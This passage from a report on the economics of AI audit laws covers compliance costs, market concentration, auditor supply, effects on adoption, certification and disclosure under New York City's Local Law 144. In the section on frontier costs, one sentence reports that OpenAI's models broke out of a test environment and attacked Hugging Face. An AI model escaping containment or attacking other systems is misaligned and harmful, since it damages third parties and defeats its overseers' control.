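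Employers and auditors mostly settle the prices of New York City's bias audits privately, so prices are hard to survey. The calculation an audit requires is simple. If it took an outside specialist 50 hours at $148 an hour, the fee would be $7,400. An employer with orderly records might need much less time, while one that never recorded applicants' sex or race would first have to obtain the data, which could cost more than the audit.

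### Frontier audits and training budgets

The figures for frontier developers are even rougher. Rinehart had language models read New York's RAISE Act and estimate the work it would require of a frontier company. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $150 to $250 an hour, the first year would cost between $160,000 and $700,000, excluding computing time and any delay.

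A federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden offers another comparison, though it would have required reports rather than audits. The Commerce Department expected it to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Trade groups called this far too low. Rinehart reports that the head of Pundi X, which is a cryptocurrency payments company and not a frontier developer, suggested that a company might pay $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

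Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the cost of training a model. The Illinois law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. Reaching the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Compliance costs of $700,000 would add 0.5% to that. Newer chips do the same work for less, but leading developers train much larger models. Ben Cottier and colleagues projected in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

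So audit fees are very unlikely to drive a frontier developer out of the market, although that alone doesn't make the audits worth having.

Changes to how a developer works could cost far more than the audit itself. OpenAI tightened its security in 2026 after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the company described "substantial engineering work" and "great cost and delays to frontier research", and said the safeguards used a meaningful amount of computing power. No audit law required these measures, but an auditor who found similar weaknesses at another developer might recommend them. The total cost of such an audit would then depend mainly on its findings.

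### How a fixed cost falls on small firms

An audit that costs $100,000 a year comes to $1,000 per customer for a developer with 100 customers, $10 for one with 10,000 and 10 cents for one with a million. If the smallest developer added $1,000 to its price, customers would go to a rival whose costs have barely changed, so it has to pay for the audit out of its profits. If those profits are too small, it leaves the market, as in the earlier example of the specialised program.

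When a seller leaves the market, its customers can lose even if they can switch to a similar product, because the remaining sellers face less competition and can charge more. Suppose, as before, that potential users value a program at anything from $0 to $100 a year, and that two equal sellers with no other costs each decide how many copies to sell. In the standard economic model of this situation, the price settles at about $33 and two-thirds of potential users buy. If an audit fee drives out one seller, the other raises the price to $50 and half of potential users buy.

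The one in six potential users who stop using the program valued it at about $42 on average, so society loses about $7 per potential user. If each use did $30 of harm, society also avoids $5 of harm per potential user, which reduces the net loss to about $2. Society also saves the cost of auditing and running the second company, which could offset the remaining loss. The higher price leaves the remaining customers worse off, but the seller receives the extra money, so it does not add to society's loss.

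Large firms don't always have the advantage. A company with 200 specialised systems may need 200 assessments and have few customers for each system. An established company may have years of poorly documented software to sort out, while a start-up can keep good records from the beginning. To see how firm size matters in practice, we have to look at laws that have been in force longer.

### What privacy and accounting rules did to competition

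The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg compared which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services before and after the law took effect. Within a week, websites had cut the number of vendors they used for European visitors by about 15%. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and market concentration, measured by the sum of squared market shares, rose by 17%. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

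Under the GDPR, websites decided which vendors' services to drop. A website could be liable for what its vendors did with personal data, so a large vendor may have looked safer. A deployer worried about an AI law could likewise buy from the best-known developer. An audit might help small developers here, because a cautious buyer could rely on a good report instead of a famous name. The GDPR gave small vendors no comparable report to show.

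By the end of 2018, total vendor use and concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels, although the change persisted among advertising vendors, the group regulators examined most closely. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg therefore provide good evidence that a compliance rule can quickly favour large suppliers, but weaker evidence that it does so permanently.

American accounting law is closer to an audit requirement. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, requires public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor examine those controls. For many years the dividing line was $75 million in shares held by outside investors, known as the "public float".

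*Regulatory costs of being public* (2024), by Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu, found more companies just below the section 404 threshold and other regulatory thresholds than there would be if companies found the rules cheap. The more value a company gives up to stay small, the more it must expect the rules to cost. From this behaviour, the paper estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median US public company 4.1% of its market value. That is far more than an auditor's bill, but it covers many rules besides section 404 and includes whatever managers dislike about them, such as distraction and exposure. The paper also found that these costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of US public companies.

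AI developers have less reason to stay below the revenue threshold in Illinois. Suppose crossing $500 million in revenue adds $5 million a year in compliance costs, which is 1% of revenue. A developer whose revenue doubles every year grows by 1% in about five days, so it would be unlikely to turn customers away to avoid an audit. The computing threshold may have more effect, since a developer can choose to stop a training run just below 10²⁶ operations. Whether that lowers welfare depends on how useful and how dangerous the extra training would have been.

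Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic found a different pattern across the US economy as a whole. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), they used data on occupations to estimate the share of their wage bills that employers spent complying with government rules between 2002 and 2014. The average was 1.34%. The share rose with employer size up to about 500 employees and then fell. If compliance were a simple fixed cost, the share would be highest for the smallest employers.

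Exemptions and weak enforcement probably protect many small employers, and the largest can spread their costs, but mid-sized employers have neither advantage. The study includes only labour costs, so it misses outside auditors' fees, which may be a heavier burden for firms without their own compliance staff. It also covers only employers that survived, so it leaves out companies that never opened because of the rules.

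These findings make the entrenchment argument weakest for frontier laws like the one in Illinois, which exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue. The developer most likely to lose out is one that has just crossed that threshold and competes with much larger companies, but even its audit bill should be small compared with its revenue. The argument is stronger for high-risk systems in Europe, where small developers get simpler forms but no exemption. New York City's law also has no exemption for small employers. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed companies and civil society groups and held a workshop with others. The themes they identified included a disproportionate burden on small and mid-sized firms, dependence on large providers, and the use of compliance as a competitive advantage. Their 15 interviews show how firms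 see the problem but are too few to measure how common it is.

### Why large developers support audit laws

On 9 September 2026, the day the governor signed California's two AI auditing bills, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer endorsed both in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* cites an earlier Politico report that Anthropic had also endorsed them.

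Endorsing these bills did not commit either company to an audit. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework, as McNerney's office emphasised in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The companies' support for binding rules is better evidence of their views on compulsory audits. Both supported the Illinois bill, which requires yearly audits, according to the Assembly analysis. Lehane confirms this for OpenAI, and also endorses a California bill that would require independent audits of companion chatbots for children and teenagers. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. He called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders of all models above a certain amount of computing power, and for the government to be able to block those that fail.

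These positions are recent. A year earlier, OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, California's law on safety disclosures by frontier developers. Legislators had already removed independent audits from the bill and raised its revenue threshold to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, calling it a solid path towards thoughtful governance, but in 2024 the company was still unsure what kind of testing regime would be appropriate or effective.

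Self-interest is an obvious explanation for large AI companies' support for regulation. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's latest proposals could create a regulatory "moat" by imposing costs that newer companies would struggle to meet. AI Squared sells AI control systems, so it could also gain from such rules. OpenAI had made a similar point in a 2025 letter to the governor: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." When Amodei published his proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. Gold reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) that a draft AI bill from the company leaked in October and put it on the defensive.

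A large developer could also have honest reasons to support regulation. One that spends heavily on safety while its competitors don't may fall behind, and a rule that binds all of them removes that disadvantage. Complying with one standard is also cheaper than complying with many. In its letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California not to duplicate or contradict what other democratic governments require. The companies have also asked for rules that would mostly apply to themselves. Lehane wants frontier requirements limited to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories", with start-ups exempt. Amodei praised SB 53's distinction between large and small companies and told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition or be accused of doing so.

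Kimura thought both explanations could be true, and the public record doesn't rule out either. OpenAI changed its position after its own models attacked another company. It may have learned something about the danger or needed to repair its reputation. Lehane attributes the change to a recent jump in capabilities. The large developers have also disagreed with one another. A Massachusetts proposal to require outside evaluations of catastrophic risk every four months divided Anthropic from Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

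The law's effect on welfare depends more on its details than on companies' motives, because a company can support a good rule out of self-interest or sincerely support one that happens to exclude its competitors. A developer that wanted to keep out competitors would gain little from an audit requirement that applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It would gain more from a lower threshold, or from rules that only a company with its own security department could follow.

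Opposition has come mainly from trade associations. The Business Software Alliance objected to a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). TechNet pointed to similar but distinct proposals in Ohio and Connecticut, and argued that developers could face technically incompatible sets of "best practices". If they are right, preparation costs would rise with each state that adopted its own system, and companies without a legal department would bear the greatest burden.

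### Who will do the audits?

According to the Assembly analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the current supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. They argued that the field lacks standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. Trade groups have an incentive to describe requirements they dislike as impossible, but the complaint also appears in the accounting press. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) wrote that the Illinois law describes "a profession that does not exist".

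Illinois needs only a handful of audits a year from 2028. These mostly check whether a developer has followed its own procedures, which accountants and security consultants know how to do. Far fewer people can test the models themselves. Many of them work for the developers, and California's independence rules will limit what recent employees can audit. In Europe, the difficulty is the number of assessments needed. People consulted by Hacker and colleagues named limited capacity at notified bodies as one of several problems, and the start-up survey that Whittaker summarised had already recommended removing bottlenecks in outside assessment.

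A shortage of auditors raises fees, but not all of the increase is a loss to society. If an auditor would do the work for $50,000 but can charge $150,000 because nobody else is available, the extra $100,000 is income for the auditor and doesn't belong in C. It can still force a developer with $100,000 in profits to leave the market, and the value of the lost product then counts in L. Time spent waiting for an auditor is a loss from the start, because the developer can't sell its product and nobody gains from the delay. Audits also take skilled people away from other safety work, which matters more when skilled people are scarce.

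Higher fees should eventually attract more auditors, and California's laws could speed this up by helping buyers recognise competent ones. However, the registration California will require is a fixed cost, which a large accounting firm can afford more easily than three researchers starting a company.

The market for frontier audits may stay small even without such barriers. With five developers and two auditors, each auditor has two or three clients and could lose half its income if one leaves over a harsh report. According to the Assembly analysis, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that evaluators receive government money or draw on a common fund, so that none depends financially on the developer it examines. It also proposed supporting new organisations that want to become evaluators.

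Financial auditing has remained concentrated for decades. Four firms audit nearly all of the largest US companies, and there were five until Arthur Andersen collapsed. If only two or three organisations could audit a frontier model, disqualifying one for poor work might leave developers unable to get the audit the law requires. An auditor that knew this might not take the threat of disqualification very seriously.

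## Do AI rules reduce adoption or raise it?

An audit requirement can lead a company to give up an AI system that was barely worth using, or persuade a cautious company to adopt one it would otherwise have avoided. Researchers have rarely measured either effect, partly because few audit laws are in force. The closest thing to a controlled test is an August 2019 experiment on American managers, which concerned AI regulation in general.

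### What managers said they would do

*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) reports an online survey experiment with managers in healthcare, transport and retail. The researchers excluded people who were not managers, worked for firms with fewer than 50 employees or had not paid attention, which left 1,245 managers. Every manager read a short passage about the spread of AI in business. The control group's passage also mentioned concerns about bias, safety and privacy, but no laws. The other managers instead read about one of four kinds of regulation. The researchers then asked the managers how many business processes, from zero to ten, they would use AI in the following year. The average answer was 3.4.

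| What the managers read about | Change in planned processes | Change relative to the average | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make firms disclose how their AI systems work and whom they affect | −0.55 | −16% | Yes |
| The agency that regulates the manager's own industry | −0.39 | −11% | No |
| Existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights | −0.62 | −18% | Yes |
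| California's consumer privacy law | −0.44 | −13% | Yes |

The figure people usually quote is a 16% fall in adoption, but the data are compatible with a fall of about 1% to 31%. Lee and colleagues concluded that rules from a specific agency deter adoption less than general rules do (11% versus 16%), but that difference is well within the margin of error.

The journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), reports the same trade-off between ethical concern and adoption. Larsen and Lee, who both co-wrote that paper, repeated the figure of about 16% in *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications* (2022).

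Smaller firms accounted for most of the fall. In firms with less than $10 million in revenue, each of the four passages reduced planned use by between 16% and 22%. In larger firms, the estimates ranged from 2% to 11%, and none was statistically significant. This pattern would be expected if compliance is largely a fixed cost, although the managers were not told what compliance would cost. The survey left out firms with fewer than 50 employees, so it provides no evidence about the smallest firms that New York City's law covers.

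Retail managers reacted most strongly. Transport managers did not reduce their plans after reading any of the passages, but they were less than a fifth of the sample. The passage about their own regulator also described an agency that wanted to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles, so it was a poor test of stricter rules.

Reading any of the four passages about AI regulation led managers to rate safety and accidents as more important. They planned to use AI in fewer places but not to spend less on it overall. Those who read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act moved about 3% of their AI budget into developing a strategy, mostly from staff training and purchased software. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* suggests that regulation might slow adoption while making consumers safer. If managers dropped the uses that worried them most, some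 of the reduction in adoption would prevent harm. The survey didn't cover which uses they would drop, however, and rating safety as more important does not by itself make AI systems safer.

Managers who read only about laws that already applied to them cut their plans at least as much as those who read about a new bill, so some companies seem to hold back because they don't know what they could be liable for. An audit that clarified their liability could increase adoption among these companies. Larsen and Lee recommended outside examinations partly to reduce this uncertainty, but the experiment did not test whether audits would have this effect.

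### What the experiment leaves out

Managers answering a seven-minute survey don't have to carry out their plans. Surprisingly, about 77% said their workplace already used machine learning. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that only 18% of American firms used AI in any business function more than six years later. The Census figure includes very small firms, but weighting firms by their number of employees raises it only to 32%. Either the survey attracted unusually advanced companies or many managers defined machine learning broadly.

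The survey also took place three years before ChatGPT. A manager in 2019 was probably imagining a project that needed specialists and months of work, but an employee can now start using a chatbot in an afternoon. A rule might deter less adoption now because AI is worth more to each company, or it might deter more because the audit would be a larger part of the total cost.

The experiment also measured only the effect of reminding managers of a law. A manager who already knew about California's privacy law had no reason to change plans after reading about it, however much the law was costing the company. The effect of an actual requirement, with a fee and a deadline, could be larger or smaller than 16%.

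None of the passages mentioned an independent auditor. The closest, for healthcare managers, described a plan by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to examine and approve medical AI before sale. It reduced planned adoption by only about 3%, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 20% fall to a 16% rise. Healthcare companies have dealt with the FDA for decades, so another check may alarm them less than it would a retailer. This is weak evidence about audits, but it suggests the 16% figure shouldn't be applied to them automatically.

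### What happened after the EU announced the AI Act

European data can show what companies did, not just what they intended to do. Most studies compare the years before and after April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) compared six years of data on approved healthcare AI devices, patent filings and venture capital from before and after the Act's announcement. They found no sustained, statistically significant change in approvals or patents. The exception was an OECD dataset in which EU and non-EU countries had different averages, but that doesn't show that the Act caused the difference.

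The lack of a detected fall in approvals is mildly reassuring, because stricter EU rules for all medical devices took effect in May 2021, a month after the AI Act was proposed, and should have made a fall more likely. But a modest effect could easily go undetected in six years of data. Many makers of medical AI also already needed outside assessment, so the proposal may have changed their plans less than those of a company selling hiring software.

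Data on new companies look worse for the Act. In Crunchbase, a commercial database with records of more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023, the creation of AI start-ups in the EU fell significantly after April 2021 relative to the United States. The yearly number in the EU could still have risen, for example from 100 to 110, if the American number rose from 100 to 150. American investors also put a lot of money into generative AI after late 2022, and the comparison can't fully separate the effect of that investment from the effect of the Act.

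In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) reach the much more favourable conclusion that EU regulation has not suppressed innovation and, together with public investment, has encouraged it. They compared the yearly average of applications to the European Patent Office in the main AI categories for 2016 to 2020 with the figure for 2021. Applications from the EU rose by 98%, against 79% for the United States and 102% for the rest of the world.

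The AI part of their evidence can't support the second claim. It covers only one year after the proposal, and many of the inventions patented in 2021 came from research that began before it. Tomić and Dragičević also compared the EU with an average of the United States, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland, weighted to match the EU's earlier record. The EU finished 3.8 percentage points ahead, but when they applied the same method to countries without an AI Act, about half showed a larger effect. The EU was also increasing its spending on chips and digital research then, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of that spending from the effect of regulation.

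They also estimate that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. The estimate relies on an OECD index of product-market regulation, which measures how much rules restrict competition in general and contains little about AI or audits. Patents record inventions by developers, so patent counts would not change if a Spanish retailer stopped using a hiring program.

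*AI in Business*, a master's thesis (Ion, 2025), compared business adoption of AI in France, which is subject to the AI Act, with adoption in Britain, which has no equivalent law. It estimated that the Act lowered adoption by 35 percentage points. That estimate is not believable as an effect of the Act, because it is nearly twice the share of American firms that use AI, and the Act's main duties for businesses hadn't started. The thesis used only two countries and one year of data after the Act became law, so any other difference between France and Britain that year would be counted as an effect of regulation.

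TechRound's *Experts Comment* cites a February 2026 survey by ACT, a trade association for app developers, in which 58% of EU and UK developers said that regulation had delayed a launch. They estimated the average loss at between €94,000 and €322,000 a year per firm. Developers with complaints are more likely to answer the survey, and the figures cover many kinds of legal uncertainty. A delay also causes a smaller loss than a cancellation, because the product eventually reaches its users.

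### Why the announcement can't show the cost of the duties

According to Fudan University, the EU AI Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The conformity assessments don't start until December 2027, so no developer has yet had to withdraw a system for failing to complete one.

A start-up may react much less to a distant cost than to one it must pay now. Suppose a founder in 2021 expected the assessment to cost €300,000, and saw a one-in-two chance that the company would survive until the duties began and a one-in-three chance that its product would count as high-risk. The expected cost was €50,000. A founder who would start a company despite that expected cost might still close it when the full €300,000 fell due.

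The announcement could also have had a larger effect than the duties will. Developers didn't have technical standards for complying, and some may have expected much higher costs than they will eventually pay. Parliament and the member states have since reduced and postponed the duties, so a founder who gave up in 2022 was reacting to a stricter law than the one that will apply.

Developers can avoid an assessment by launching early, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start, unless the developer later significantly changes the design. This could increase the number of products launched before the deadline and reduce the number launched afterwards. A study that ended before the deadline would record only the increase.

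New York City's law would allow a better test because its audits have been compulsory since July 2023. A researcher could compare employers in the city with similar employers elsewhere. But the law doesn't require employers to register their tools, so there is no official record of which employers stopped using one.

### How an audit could enlarge a market

The opposite effect starts from a problem that the economist George Akerlof described in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). The seller of a used car usually knows whether it is good, but the buyer doesn't. Buyers therefore offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of the best cars refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the average, so buyers offer even less.

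The same thing could happen with hiring programs. Suppose their value to a shop is spread evenly from $0 to $100, and each one costs two-thirds of its value to supply, because better programs need more testing and support. Every program is worth more than it costs, so all of them should sell if shops can tell them apart. Suppose they can't. At a price of $60, developers will supply the programs worth up to $90. Those are worth $45 on average, so no shop will pay $60. If the price falls to $45, only programs worth up to $67.50 remain, and their average value is $33.75. At any price, the average program supplied is worth less than the price, so nothing sells.

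If shops learned from an accurate audit what each program was worth, every program would sell. Welfare would rise by about $17 per program, before audit costs.

Hayne Leland extended the argument to minimum standards in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). A standard can help even if buyers learn only that a product has passed. The table applies this to the hiring programs, again leaving out the cost of the audits.

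| Minimum value needed to pass | Share of all programs sold | Welfare gain per program, averaged over all programs |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0% | $0 |
| $20 | 40% | $5.33 |
| $33.33 | 67% | $14.81 |
| $50 | 50% | $12.50 |
| $80 | 20% | $6.00 |

With a minimum value of $20, the price settles at $40, the average value of programs worth between $20 and $60. Better programs cost more than $40 to supply, so they stay off the market. Raising the minimum to $33.33 makes buyers confident enough to pay for even the best program. Raising it further only removes programs that would have sold.

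Leland found that minimum standards are most likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality and have little use for a poor product, demand doesn't depend much on price, and quality is cheap to improve. He also warned that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, since a smaller supply keeps prices up. His warning is relevant to AI because large developers have helped design the rules they endorse.

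People buy a great deal of AI without any audit, because they can try a chatbot for a week and see whether it helps, so AI markets are clearly not in the state Akerlof described. Most American businesses without AI say it doesn't apply to their operations, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, and an audit wouldn't change that.

Buyers learn much less from experience with a hiring program. An employer sees how the people it hired turn out, but never finds out whether the people it rejected would have been better. Medical and credit-scoring systems can have the same problem. An audit could increase adoption most in these markets, if it measured what buyers want to know. New York City's audit covers only differences between groups, but it could still reassure an employer worried about a discrimination claim.

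### Do labels change what people use?

Experiments on certification labels have produced mixed results. In a representative Swiss survey of 302 people, labels increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, particularly where the stakes were high. In three experiments published in 2026, a simple label raised trust in a system and the stated intention to use it. Related work found that labels listing the principles behind the certificate had a stronger effect than plain ones, and that people who had seen a labelled system later trusted unlabelled ones less.

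Another study, with 436 participants, found that a seal had no effect on trust, according to *Explained or Certified?*, a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI. Explanations of how the system worked did improve people's understanding of it.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) discusses possible reasons for earlier null results. People may not recognise a label or know what it certifies, or they may already trust the system enough that a label adds nothing. The paper studies software that invests money for its customers, and its title raises the possibility that a mathematical check of the software is "irrelevant" to the trust people report "yet decisive" for how they invest. If people can change their behaviour without reporting a change in trust, surveys about trust will miss some of the effect on adoption.

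Who issues the label also matters. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), labels from an unbiased third party were the most popular. In a separate online experiment, consumers seemed to approve more of non-profit certifiers than of companies that certify for profit. Consumers could therefore approve less of audits required by law, since the developer or deployer usually pays a private auditor.

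These experiments mostly asked members of the public about imaginary or unfamiliar products. A company buying hiring software has lawyers and a budget, so it may read the audit report instead of looking for a seal. More importantly, greater trust is a benefit only if it is warranted. If a label persuades a hospital to adopt a faulty diagnostic tool, adoption rises and welfare falls. High-risk AI systems in the EU will carry the CE mark, which already appears on toys and lifts, and in most cases the developer will have done the assessment. Buyers who mistake the mark for independent approval will trust some systems too much.

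### Would voluntary certification be enough?

If buyers value audits, good developers have a reason to pay for them without a law. Suppose an accurate audit costs $10 for each of the hiring programs above. A program worth $90 costs $60 to supply, so its developer can pay for the audit and still make a profit. Once the best programs have certificates, shops will assume that the rest are worse, and developers of the next best will want certificates too. This continues down to programs worth $30, which bring in just enough above their supply cost to cover the audit. Without audits, the market sold nothing. With them, it produces an average gain of about $8 per program, counting the programs that go unsold. Making the audit compulsory would add nothing, because programs worth less than $30 still couldn't cover its cost.

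The argument depends on buyers drawing the right conclusion from a missing certificate. The experiment in which people lost trust in unlabelled systems suggests that some do. Where buyers ignore labels or can't tell a demanding certificate from an easy one, a good developer gains little by paying for an audit. A legal minimum helps in that case because it doesn't rely on buyers to read or compare certificates.

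Voluntary certification can also reward lenient auditors, since a developer can choose the one most likely to approve its product. Competition won't necessarily correct this. In laboratory markets with two rival sellers, inaccurate certification was more profitable than accurate, especially where competition was intense. A compulsory audit has the same problem if the developer still chooses the auditor, although a regulator can at least disqualify auditors who do poor work.

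The strongest reason to make audits mandatory is harm to people other than the buyer and seller. A shop will pay for a certificate showing that a program finds good workers, because the shop benefits. It has much less reason to pay for one showing that the program treats rejected applicants fairly, unless it fears a lawsuit or bad publicity. Similarly, the developer of a frontier model has less reason to pay for audits that protect strangers who might die in an attack the model made easier. Voluntary audits can therefore solve much of the problem Akerlof described, that buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, and still leave most of the harm to others.

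California's voluntary audit scheme under SB 813 will provide some evidence. If developers of hiring and medical software buy audits without being required to, their customers probably value the audits. If few do, customers may not care about audits or may not yet trust the auditors, and these two explanations would have different implications for a mandate.

### How large the effect could be

For frontier developers, an audit rule like the one in Illinois probably has almost no effect on adoption, because the fees are relatively small and developers don't have to wait for the auditor before a release.

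For everyday systems, the only usable figures come from the manager experiment, in which planned uses fell by about 16% on average, by about 20% in small firms, and perhaps not at all in large ones. A small shop that had to pay for an $8,000 audit might well react more strongly than a manager who had only read a paragraph. If several shops shared the audit, the effect could be much smaller. Some label experiments suggest that certification makes people more willing to use AI, but nobody has shown that an AI audit requirement increased sales across a whole market.

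The evidence is therefore compatible with anything from a small increase in adoption to a fall of about a fifth. An increase is most likely where buyers can't judge quality for themselves. Adoption of specialised products could fall by more, because a developer that can't cover a fixed fee withdraws the product from all its customers at once. Researchers have firmer measurements of the effects of older rules, such as those on coronary stents and personal data in apps, but not yet of AI rules.

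A 16% fall in adoption would be hard to see in the statistics. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, American firms expected adoption to rise from 18% to 22% within six months. If a rule reduced that 22% by 16%, adoption would be about 18.5%, which would look like a six-month pause in growth.

A drop in adoption could be large enough to decide whether a rule is worthwhile. In an example from Burnat and Davidson's model, a strong audit lowered welfare once about 27% of systems disappeared, if each was worth $100,000. If each was worth $200,000, the threshold was about 12%. A 16% loss would therefore leave society better off in the first case and worse off in the second. Both thresholds assume that the audit removes all of the expected harm from the remaining systems. If it removed less, a smaller loss of systems would be enough to lower welfare.

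## How much harm do AI audits prevent?

An auditor's report helps a rejected job applicant only if somebody acts on it. The auditor first has to look for the right problem and find it (*detection*). The finding then has to reach someone with a reason to respond, such as a regulator, a customer or the developer's own managers (*disclosure*). Finally, the developer or deployer has to repair the system or withdraw it. An audit requirement can also prevent harm when auditors find nothing, if developers take more care because they expect an inspection (*deterrence*).

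A weak step in an audit reduces the value of all the others. The résumé program in the opening example does $20,000 of harm a year to applicants, and an audit costs $8,000. Suppose the auditor has a 60% chance of noticing that the program marks down mothers, the employer has a 50% chance of acting on the report, and the repair removes half the harm. On average, the audit prevents 15% of the harm, or $3,000 a year, well below its cost. If the prospect of an audit led the developer to remove a third of the harm beforehand, the total prevented would rise to about $8,700, slightly more than the audit costs.

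Deterrence is hard to measure because it doesn't show up in audit reports. If an auditor finds no problems for five years, that may be because developers have become careful or because the auditor has stopped looking for problems.

### When auditors get it wrong

Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems are dangerous. Auditors catch 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fail 10% of the safe ones. If systems that fail have to stay off the market, the audits stop 40 dangerous systems and 95 safe ones. About 70% of the systems that fail are safe, because safe systems far outnumber dangerous ones.

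Before counting the cost of the audits, blocking therefore raises welfare only if the net harm from a dangerous system is more than about 2.4 times the net benefit from a safe one. If a safe system adds $30,000 a year to welfare, a dangerous one would have to reduce it by more than about $71,000 a year.

| | Dangerous systems stopped | Safe systems stopped | Safe systems stopped for each dangerous one |
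|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 40 | 95 | 2.4 |
| Auditors wrongly fail only 2% of safe systems | 40 | 19 | 0.5 |
| Only 5 of the 1,000 systems are dangerous | 4 | 99.5 | 25 |
| A system stays off the market only if a second auditor also fails it | 32 | 9.5 | 0.3 |

When dangerous systems are rare, even fairly accurate auditors stop many safe ones. Losing 25 useful systems to stop one dangerous one might be worthwhile if it could help somebody kill thousands of people, but probably not if it was a mediocre hiring program. In the table, a second audit helps a lot because the two auditors make unrelated mistakes. If both used the same flawed test, they would mostly agree, and the second audit would add little.

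Wrongly failing a safe system also does less harm if the system can return to use. If a developer can appeal and clear a safe system within a month, society loses a twelfth of the system's yearly value. Blocking failed systems then raises net welfare if a dangerous system's yearly harm is more than about 0.2 times a safe system's yearly benefit. If the developers of the 40 dangerous systems repair them, users get those systems back too.

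The ten dangerous systems that pass make up about 1.2% of all passing systems, while dangerous systems made up 5% of all systems before the audit. A system that passes is therefore less likely to be dangerous, but it still could be.

Nobody has measured these error rates for AI audits in general. Measuring them requires knowing which systems were really dangerous, which usually means examining them again with a better method.

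### What New York City's employers published

New York City's Local Law 144 relies almost entirely on disclosure. Employers publish their impact ratios, and applicants and the public are supposed to put pressure on employers with bad results. The usual standard is the "four-fifths rule", under which US regulators generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This rule of thumb does not settle whether an employer broke discrimination law.

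For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit report.

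The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit report were breaking the law. Some may not use hiring software, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the way they use it. The law applies if the employer relies only on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges its own case, and two employers can use the same program but have different duties. Others may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, may have put the report where it is hard to find, or may have decided to keep a finished audit private. Some may also send the notice by email.

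Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but can't tell how many of the rest are violating the law. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many hiring tools, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search.

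Employers have a good reason to hide a bad result. The fine for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or in theory up to $547,500 a year, but a lawyer could use a published ratio of 0.6 in a discrimination case that might cost the employer far more. Requiring employers to publish their findings can therefore give them less reason to look for problems.

### What the audits measured

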